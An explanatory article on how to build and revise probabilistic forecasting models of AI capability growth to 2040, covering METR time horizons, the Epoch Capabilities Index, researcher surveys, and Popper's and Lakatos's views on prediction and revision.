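# Modelling the course of AI development to 2040 and revising the model as evidence arrives

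## What a revisable model of AI progress contains

A trajectory model of AI progress describes how capable and how widely used artificial intelligence (AI) systems may become over a period of years. It assigns a probability to each course development could take and includes rules for changing those probabilities as new evidence arrives. Policy officials, data-centre investors and research managers all act on some view of where the technology is going, and a model lets other people inspect and correct that view.

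In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs, and predicted human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report also used the brain as a reference, but to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and gave 2050 as its central date. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that recounts this history, instead starts from the measured performance of AI systems on tasks of known difficulty.

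Methods for forecasting AI progress are still new. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that too few forecasts have known outcomes to judge any forecaster's accuracy, and that the most influential models lack independent validation.

### Four kinds of model

The AI Futures Model is a computer simulation that estimates when AI will reach certain milestones. It extends a measured trend in the difficulty of coding tasks AI can do and adds the effect of AI on the speed of AI research. One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

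Governments tend to work with scenarios, each a coherent account of one way the future could go. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", that civil servants can use to test policies. The scenarios can overlap, and the Office deliberately did not assess how likely each one is.

appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, written for European decision-makers, does attach numbers. In August 2026 the institute gave a plateau in AI capabilities over the following 36 months a 5% chance, continued progress at the recent pace 50%, and accelerated progress 45%. The institute calls these three courses projections. Since they exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, the more exact word is branches.

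Realistic Futures of AI's *Baseline Article* is a prose account of AI from 2025 to 2040. It labels one path the most probable, but it has no equations and gives none of its scenarios a numerical probability. In *About This Project*, Dinkla describes a personal knowledge base with weekly research updates and a baseline that he rewrites when the evidence warrants it. The article adds little evidence of its own about AI because it is one person's synthesis of other people's work, but it is a useful example of a model in words.

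Only the simulation and the prose baseline extend to 2040, but a model of any of these kinds has to specify what it predicts, what data it starts from, how it projects that data forward, how probable each outcome is, and what would change its predictions.

### What the model predicts

The choice of which quantity to forecast can matter more than any later step in building the model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can, but forecasters define it in several ways. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. When researchers in the same survey were asked about the full automation of human labour instead, the median was 2116, 69 years later.

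It therefore helps to separate what goes into AI development, what the systems can do, and how much people use them. A model that covers only capability leaves adoption to be inferred from it. The appliedAI branches, for example, differ only in the speed of technical progress.

The main input is compute, the computing resources developers need to build and run AI systems. For example, training a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days uses ten times as much compute as training on the same chips for ten days.

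The basic measure of AI capability is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In SWE-bench, for example, an AI system has to resolve problems that programmers reported in real software projects. Once the best systems score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach this point, known as saturation, within two years of release. A model that runs to 2040 needs a measure that covers a wider range of capability, and two are in common use.

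One is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets it out, runs as follows:

1. METR pays experts in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
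2. The AI system attempts each of more than a hundred tasks, six times over.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%, and it is always shorter.

A horizon of two hours is easy to misread. The two hours are how long the tasks take humans, and AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps, using software tools) are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed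 results on the rest.

The other long ruler is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* it combines results from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model receives a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and a statistical fit finds the values that best explain all the scores at once through one equation:

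expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. When the index rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

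The index's units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it describes an index value as an abstract number that needs converting back into benchmark scores. The index is good for comparing models over periods longer than any single benchmark lasted, but a forecast that it will reach some value in 2035 means little until someone works out what a system with that score could do.

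### The data at the start

A model starts from a series of dated measurements, and a fast-growing series is usually summarised by its doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the doubling time of the time horizon at about seven months from 2019 onwards, with a possible acceleration since 2024. At that rate, the time horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI Futures Project considers a doubling time of four months a fair description of more recent progress, which is equivalent to eightfold growth a year.

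The model has to account for the error in each measurement. METR (2026) reports that the error bars on a time horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so a measured horizon of four hours could really be two hours or eight. In a long-range model, a starting value that is wrong by a factor of two moves every later date by only one doubling time, which is seven months at the older rate. An error in the doubling time itself does more harm, because it compounds with each year of the extrapolation.

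The series is also narrower than its name suggests, because METR's tasks come mostly from software and research. When METR applied the same method to tasks that require operating a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A modeller who uses the software series to make claims about all office work is assuming that the results apply there too, and should state that assumption in writing.

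### Carrying the data forward

The simplest equation assumes that the doubling time stays constant:

value after t months = starting value × 2^(t / doubling time)

Suppose, for illustration, that a horizon of 10 hours doubles every six months. After three years it would be 10 × 2⁶ = 640 hours. This result is a projection because it depends on the assumption that the doubling time stays constant, and the equation is not evidence for that assumption.

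More elaborate models include the causes of the doubling. Many of them use effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a company triples its compute and also finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to perform a fifth of them. He then simulated how long developers would take to achieve that increase.

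The published growth figures should be read with some care. The Realistic Futures baseline cites a Google DeepMind paper for growth in effective compute of roughly ten times a year, made up of about 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 to 6 times from algorithms. The product of these factors is between 11 and 22, so the tenfold figure is at or just below the bottom of the range they imply. The difference between tenfold and twentyfold annual growth compounds into a very large gap over several years.

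Growth may slow if drivers such as investment, chips or electricity run short, and it would speed up if AI accelerated AI research. The AI Futures Model has equations for both effects. Scenario teams address the same questions through argument, asking experts which circumstances could plausibly occur together. This lets them consider politics and public trust, which are hard to express in equations, but modellers who use equations have to state how large each effect is.

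### Probabilities

A single line into the future is almost certain to be wrong, so the model needs a spread of outcomes. Two terms describe it. The median is the value with half of the probability on either side, and a probability interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project provided an example of both in December 2025, in his forecast for the full automation of coding. His median was mid-2032. He saw a 10% chance of an earlier date than mid-2027 and a 10% chance of a later one than 2085, which makes the span between those dates an 80% interval. It is very lopsided, with five years before the median and more than fifty after it, and anyone who quotes only "2032" has lost most of the forecast. (The dates illustrate the form only: within three months AI Futures Project had moved to shorter timelines.)

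Part of such a spread comes from calculation. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the share of runs in which a milestone arrives by a given year serves as its probability. But the runs reflect only the uncertainty that the modellers put in, and AI Futures Project concedes that many of the values in its model are intuitive guesses. Lifland's simulation gave a median of late 2030. He added about a year and a half by judgement, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Such an adjustment is legitimate as long as the forecaster publishes both figures, as Lifland did.

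### Rules for revision

A model becomes revisable when its author writes down, before the evidence arrives, what would change it. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of AI Futures Project, published such a list with the December forecast. He would count AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for later ones. He did not say what threefold growth would mean, or how far either result would move him. Even so, his rule is much firmer than the entry in the Realistic Futures baseline under which "an unexpected architectural jump" would invalidate the model. Two honest readers could disagree about whether such a jump had happened.

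Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers, which are values of an observable indicator at which planners must reassess. In one of their examples, the assumptions behind the longer timelines would need revision once AI automates more than 50% of AI research. Reaching a trigger starts a review, and planners calculate separately how large the resulting change should be.

A forecast can change because new data arrive or because the model itself is improved. When AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model, its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, and the group attributes more of that change to better modelling than to events in the world. A record of revisions should separate the two causes so that readers don't mistake a correction to the model for news about AI.

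### Why 2040 is an awkward date

The period from late 2026 to the end of 2040 is a little over fourteen years. METR's time-horizon series begins with models from 2019, so it covers about seven years, and no current series on AI agents is as long as the forecast period. AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. This rule justifies extrapolating to about 2033, which leaves the second half of the period with little empirical support. Small differences in growth rate also compound over so many years. A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles 24 times in fourteen years, while one that doubles every four months doubles 42 times, and their total growth differs by a factor of about 260,000.

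For some decisions, however, 2040 is close. A data centre takes two to four years from decision to operation, according to the appliedAI Institute, and the Realistic Futures baseline cites waits of up to five years for transformers and other electrical equipment. Those lead times fit within the period, but the things built will outlast it. Power stations and pension laws have to work for decades, and a child who started school in 2026 will finish at about the time the model ends. People making these decisions cannot wait for a long enough data series, so they need a model whose later years are explicitly marked as uncertain and which someone keeps up to date.

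The work follows roughly the order of the parts. The modeller turns vague claims into forecasts that can be proved wrong, chooses and grades the measurements, extends the trends and looks for points where they might bend, and then models the feedback from AI into AI research. Next, the modeller writes scenarios that allow for political decisions and shocks, assigns them probabilities, chooses indicators and triggers, and sets out the arithmetic for revision. A published forecast that went through several revisions between 2025 and 2026 is used to test the method on a real case, and scoring shows over the years how well the model predicted. The worked examples use an invented model with three branches: growth in AI capabilities falls below its recent rate (slowdown), stays at that rate (trend), or rises above it because AI speeds up AI research (feedback). The numbers in this model are for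 teaching only and are not estimates.

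## Telling a forecast from a prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper divided statements about the future into conditional predictions and unconditional prophecies. A conditional prediction has the form "if A, then B". For example, water will boil if someone heats the kettle enough, and a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the state controls their prices, and nobody punishes illegal sellers. A prophecy states B without any condition. It may have no better basis than a dream and still come true by accident.

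Scientists also make unconditional statements, but they derive them from conditional ones. A doctor who knows the course of scarlet fever and has diagnosed it in a patient can say that a rash will appear. Popper argued that such reasoning can support long-range predictions only about systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. The solar system comes close enough for astronomers to predict eclipses long in advance. He thought it a mistake to expect similar predictions from social scientists, because society keeps changing, mostly without repeating itself.

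### Applying the distinction to technology

Another of Popper's arguments, summarised in the 1959 review *Historical Laws*, bears more directly on AI. It holds that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, so no rational method can predict the course of history. Progress in AI consists largely of new knowledge, so this objection clearly applies to a model of AI development to 2040.

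In a 1957 preface, quoted in naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper wrote that his argument rules out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. How well we can predict AI progress therefore depends heavily on how far it needs ideas that nobody has had yet.

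*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from hard work and money, and people estimate it fairly well. The paper's extreme example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a predictable rate. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major open problem. Before accepting a forecast that relies on grind, Armstrong and Sotala would require the forecaster to show that no new insight is necessary. In a trajectory model, the number of AI chips in 2028 depends mostly on grind, while a successor to today's neural networks would require insight. The time horizon depends on both, so its trend is a better guide to the next two years than to the next fourteen.

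In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Popper accepted that trends exist but insisted that they last only while certain conditions last. He accused the philosopher John Stuart Mill, and others who believed in laws of historical development, of treating trends as unconditional. A modeller can meet this objection by naming the conditions. "Training compute will keep growing" becomes a projection when it is restated as "training compute will keep growing as long as investors pay for it and the electricity is available".

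Popper's two categories have no obvious place for a claim such as "50% likely by 2035". Such a claim is unconditional, yet the forecaster can derive it from conditional ones:

P(event) = P(event if the condition holds) × P(condition holds) + P(event if it fails) × P(condition fails)

Suppose investment has a 60% chance of continuing to grow, and a milestone has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't (the numbers are invented). The probability of the milestone arriving by 2035 is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.50. This is the doctor's reasoning with probabilities instead of certainties. It works for a system that is neither isolated nor repetitive, though the answer is much less certain than the date of an eclipse. Unlike an eclipse, AI development may also change because someone published a forecast.

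The distinction therefore needs an amendment before modellers can use it, because some unconditional predictions can be tested. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The prediction is unconditional, but once the rules of the test are agreed, anyone can check it in 2029. A claim deserves to be called a prophecy if it is unconditional and also specifies no observation that would count against it. "AI will eventually transform every part of life" is an example, because "eventually" sets no deadline after which the claim would be false.

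### Six tests for a claim about 2040

Readers can check a claim about 2040 if the forecaster has supplied six things:

1. A defined event. Two people who disagree about AI should be able to agree afterwards on whether the event happened. Armstrong and Sotala mention a predicted "Omega point" in 2040, where a reader has to study the original paper to learn what would count as one.
2. A date. "By 31 December 2035" is a date, and "within a generation" is not.
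3. A probability. One reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. A number shows how far apart they are.
4. Stated conditions. The forecaster writes down whether the claim assumes, for example, that no government caps the size of training runs. If the probability covers every course of events, the forecaster should state that too.
5. A rule for resolution. It names the data source and the person who decides, and it provides for the source disappearing before the date.
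6. An observation, named in advance, that would lower the probability. It has to be possible well before the date. Without one, a claim about 2040 is safe from evidence for fourteen years.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview about the month-by-month scenario that AI Futures Project published in 2025, Lifland points out that vague statements are more likely to be true than detailed ones. If a scenario contains five independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Lifland's team tried to choose what it thought most likely on the main points, such as the timing, and then filled in details that it considered improbable. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AI systems develop in the story.

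A detailed scenario is still useful, because critics can object to particular steps in it. But its author needs to tell readers which sentences are forecasts and which are illustration, because no one else can. Passing all six tests also doesn't make a forecast good. A forecast that gives a 95% chance of AI running every factory in Europe by 2028 could be easy to check and still be very poor.

### How definitions move dates

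The definition of the event is the easiest of the six to underrate. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. The survey used two definitions of human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

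The survey team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curves reach 50%, the median, in 2047 for tasks (1,714 respondents) and 2116 for occupations (774 respondents). They reach 10% in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The two definitions are therefore ten years apart for a planner who worries mainly about early arrival, but 69 years apart for one who plans around the median.

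The gap is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Sarma and colleagues, in the RAND review, interpret the later date as requiring companies to deploy the machines, but the survey's wording rules this out. Both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and don't know its cause. They note that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others, including one that required respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to go. The gap is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample, because surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than sixty years.

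The format of the question mattered even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents were given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half were given years and supplied the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Comparing two published dates therefore requires checking whether the questions were put the same way.

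### Capability, deployment and effect on society

Some disagreements about dates come from forecasters aiming at different targets. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society. "AI will take over software testing by 2035" could be a claim about any of them:

- Capability: an AI system finds at least as many faults as professional testers do in a fixed set of programs.
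- Deployment: more than half of software companies tell a national statistics office that AI does most of their testing.
- Effect on society: the number of people employed as software testers falls to half its 2025 level.

Each version needs its own data and its own date, and any one of them can come true while the others fail. Companies may leave a capable system unused because they cannot check its work, or use it widely and gain less than the usage figures suggest. Dinkla's prose baseline, *Realistic AI Futures 2025–2040*, contains an example. The AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production systems, while its staff reported productivity gains of between 20% and 40%. The first figure measures deployment inside one company, and the second is a rough measure of effect.

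The targets don't have to arrive in that order. According to the same baseline, companies cited AI as a reason for 55,000 job cuts in 2025, mostly in anticipation of gains nobody had yet measured. A modeller who forecasts only capability and assumes social effects follow a few years later would have got the timing of those cuts wrong.

Even with separate targets, definitions remain a problem. Both questions in the 2023 survey were about capability, but their answers were decades apart.

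### Rewriting a claim from the Realistic Futures baseline

The baseline's description of its most probable course for 2030 to 2040, the "moderately accelerating path", is one sentence long. It combines continued model improvements, more capable agents and AI-integrated teams with "partial AGI-like systems in narrow domains" and "no runaway recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements faster.

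Most of these predictions are too poorly defined to test. Model improvements continue on nearly every path, including the baseline's high-acceleration one, so they cannot help a reader tell the paths apart. "Partial AGI-like systems in narrow domains" is even less clear. AGI is general by definition, and a partial, narrow system that only resembles it might be any successful program of the past ten years. The claim about self-improvement does rule something out, but Dinkla doesn't specify how fast improvement must be to count as "runaway".

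The baseline labels one of its three paths "most probable" but gives no number. If the paths excluded one another and covered every possibility, that label would fit any probability from just over a third to almost 100%. The baseline also lists wildcards outside the three paths, so even the lower limit is uncertain. Dinkla gives a little more detail on conditions, stating that the milestones up to 2030 assume "continued progress without major disruption", but doesn't define "major".

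The baseline handles contrary evidence better than most prose accounts because it has a section on what would invalidate it. The list includes the architectural jump (a replacement for the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models), cheap and effectively unlimited compute, and robust self-improving agents. But it sets no threshold for any of these, and self-improving agents show why thresholds matter. Dinkla reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, raised its score on the SWE-bench software test from 20% to 50%. He concludes that this is "not yet" recursive self-improvement in the full sense, though "the boundary is blurring". He may well be right, but nobody has fixed the boundary, so a reader in 2032 could still say the same of a much stronger result.

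In the baseline, "no runaway recursive self-improvement" does not mean that AI will stay below superhuman level. The baseline cites an argument from Google DeepMind that even if single models stopped improving at human level, developers could run millions of copies in parallel, and the group might outperform any human organisation. Anyone rewriting the claim therefore has to choose whether to test how fast AI improves or whether it becomes superhuman. The version in the table tests only the speed of improvement. Its numbers are for teaching and are not Dinkla's.

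| Test | As published | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "No runaway recursive self-improvement" | In no period of 24 months does the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by more than three times its rise from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 |
| Date | 2030 to 2040 | All 24-month periods that end between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2040 |
| Probability | "Most probable" | 80% |
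| Conditions | No "major disruption", for the milestones up to 2030 | None: the 80% covers wars, recessions and new laws |
| Resolution | No rule | Epoch AI's scores, with both rises taken from the same edition of the index; if Epoch AI stops publishing, three judges named in advance choose a replacement |
| Observation that lowers the probability | New paradigm, unlimited compute or self-improving agents, without thresholds | Before the end of 2029, a 24-month rise of more than 1.5 times the rise from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 |

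The rewritten claim is narrower than the original, and it concerns whether progress accelerates rather than whether AI systems cause the acceleration. If companies suddenly tripled their spending on chips and the index jumped, the forecast would fail even though no AI system had improved itself. The forecast would hold if AI systems took over all AI research but progress did not accelerate. A second forecast, about the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, could cover the cause. Armstrong and Sotala expect such differences whenever someone extracts a checkable prediction from a loose one, and they add that the original author may not accept the result. They advise looking for the most reasonable testable version, without weakening claims one dislikes or strengthening claims one favours.

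### What 95 earlier predictions looked like

The same authors examined past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor had given a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the predictor had named one.

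The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. They also tended to fall a similar number of years after the prediction was made, with 34 of the 95 placing human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI showed much the same pattern. The data did not support the popular joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Among the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

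Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer, but the two researchers had taken it for a record of who was an expert. Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

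*Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, sorts the same data by occupation. In predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among researchers working specifically on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose it as a career, and that alone would produce an early median, so the 2033 date doesn't establish that AGI researchers know more.

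The tendency to predict a date a couple of decades away partly survives the correction. Armstrong's regrouping found that 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were between 10 and 25 years ahead, but only 13% of those from the group outside AI research and futurism were. The data consist of 95 predictions over six decades, some of them by the same people, so they cannot support much more than that. Armstrong himself called them "incredibly sparse". In the large surveys, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years ahead in 2016 and 24 years ahead in 2023, so it has not stayed at a constant distance, although the latest figure falls within the 10-to-25-year range.

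One proposed explanation for the range is that a date twenty years off makes present work on AI seem relevant, but probably can't be checked until the predictor's career is over or nearly over. Armstrong and Sotala also cite research finding that experts do well when they get quick feedback on their guesses and badly when they don't. Forecasters predicting events in 2040 don't get quick feedback, but they can get some by adding interim predictions that fall due within a year or two, which is the practical reason for the sixth test.

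### Revising a model after every miss

Interim predictions can fail repeatedly without changing the belief behind them. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone by 2027, misses, moves the date to 2029, misses again and moves it to 2031. The first two forecasts were checkable and wrong, but the forecaster has kept the belief that produced them. Popper (1962) recalled this pattern from psychology and politics in *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*. Admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler found those thinkers' theories verified everywhere: "Whatever happened always confirmed it."

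A model must be open to correction to be useful. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging the whole series of versions. In his account, scientists protect a core idea by changing the assumptions around it. He considered this legitimate as long as the changes lead to new predictions and at least some of those come true, and he called such a series progressive. He called a series degenerating if each change only accommodates facts already known.

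In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look for it. In 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune close to that place. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both proposals were meant to preserve Newton's theory, and an observer with a telescope could have shown either to be wrong.

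The same standard works for a trajectory model. Take an invented case in which a model predicts a time horizon of one month by the end of 2027 and the measured value is one week. The modeller could respond in several ways:

- "The one-month horizon will arrive in 2029 instead." This moves the date and explains nothing. It is a new forecast, but it doesn't make the model behind it any more credible.
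- "The tests no longer measure real ability." This only rescues the old claim, unless the modeller also names a better test and the score that AI systems will reach on it.
- "Developers ran short of training material for long tasks." If this is right, horizons should keep growing at the old rate in fields where a computer can check the answers and so produce new training material, such as mathematics, and at about half that rate elsewhere. The old model didn't predict such a split, and measurements by the end of 2028 could refute it.

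The last response is progressive in Lakatos's sense if the split appears. If it doesn't, the modeller should give up the explanation and also lower the probability of the original model.

When a forecast is a probability, a miss does not always mean the forecast was wrong. A forecaster who gave a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 thought it equally likely not to arrive, and may have nothing to revise if it doesn't. Scoring rules assess such forecasts by comparing many stated probabilities with outcomes. Repeated misses at high confidence are stronger evidence of a mistake. If someone three times gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving within two years and it never arrives, the probability of that run would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, if the forecasts were independent. They rarely are, because one wrong assumption can spoil all three. In that case the forecaster should look for the shared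 assumption instead of just moving the date a fourth time.

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating series, and critics have objected that a stubborn defender can therefore always ask for more time. A modeller can set a deadline by writing down, before the first forecast falls due, how many confident misses they will tolerate before dropping the core assumption, and which rival model they will then adopt.

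## Choosing measurements and grading them

Two people can settle an argument about a missed forecast only if both accept the measurement used to judge it. A model of AI progress uses data on the inputs to AI development, the capability of the systems, and their use. Some figures come from audited accounts and others from company blog posts, so the modeller has to decide how far to trust each series before extending any of them.

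### Inputs

Modellers often start with training compute because it depends on physical chips, which outsiders can count at least roughly. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models (the most capable of their time) grows four- to fivefold a year, which means it doubles every five to six months. Sarma and colleagues cite this estimate in their RAND review. It is more than two years old, so a modeller starting in late 2026 should first check that recent models still fit it.

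Companies pay for chips and buildings before they get compute from them, so capital spending is an early sign of changes in supply. In October 2025 CNBC put the big technology companies' spending at $380 billion, and a modeller should update this figure with each new set of quarterly accounts. The accounts often combine AI chips with warehouses and other property. They also record money spent, so higher chip prices can look the same as more chips.

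Electrical power limits how many chips a site can run. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts (an invented figure), including its share of the cooling, a 300-megawatt data centre can run 200,000 of them. Developers announce far more capacity than they have connected, so the series should count only working sites.

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest input to measure, because researchers have to infer it from the compute that successive models needed to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year. Combined with four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, this implies that effective compute grows 24- to 30-fold a year. The factors in the Realistic Futures baseline gave 11- to 22-fold growth. Most of the difference comes from the efficiency estimate, so efficiency needs the widest error range of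 the four inputs.

Using the efficiency estimate to predict Epoch AI's capability scores is also partly circular, because Epoch AI derives the estimate from those scores. A good fit is therefore not independent confirmation.

### From task times to a time horizon

METR usually has about four people attempt each task, and it reads the time horizon off the curve that it fits to an AI system's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as:

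log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes humans t minutes. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The value of α rises with the system's general ability, and β measures how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles.

Suppose an invented system has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0, so log₂(t) = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7 and the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At 80% the odds are 4 and their natural logarithm is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (4.2 − 1.386) / 0.6 = 4.69 and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, or about a fifth of the 50% horizon. On an eight-hour task, the system has a 24% chance of success under the same curve.

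The 80% horizon is read from the fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, rather than measured separately. METR points out that a system's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the system improves on tasks it rarely completes. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve can cross 80% at a shorter task length.

METR's choice of tasks also affects the result. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table shows five of them, with horizons in minutes and confidence intervals in brackets.

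| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |

The models were the same in both editions, but the trend became steeper because the values for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR did not retest the earliest models and instead combined their old values with the new ones.

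### How far to trust a horizon

Long tasks are the weakest part of the January suite. METR had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks across the whole suite lack a valid human measurement.

When a system completes almost every task in a suite, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives this horizon as about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

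A few results can therefore change the value a lot. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the first suite, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Most were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems, which AI companies train their models to solve. METR keeps some tasks private, which makes it harder to train on those exact tasks, but a company can still train on similar ones.

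Errors in the calculation have mattered less so far. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise in the data. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is less than six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. The values in the table predate the correction.

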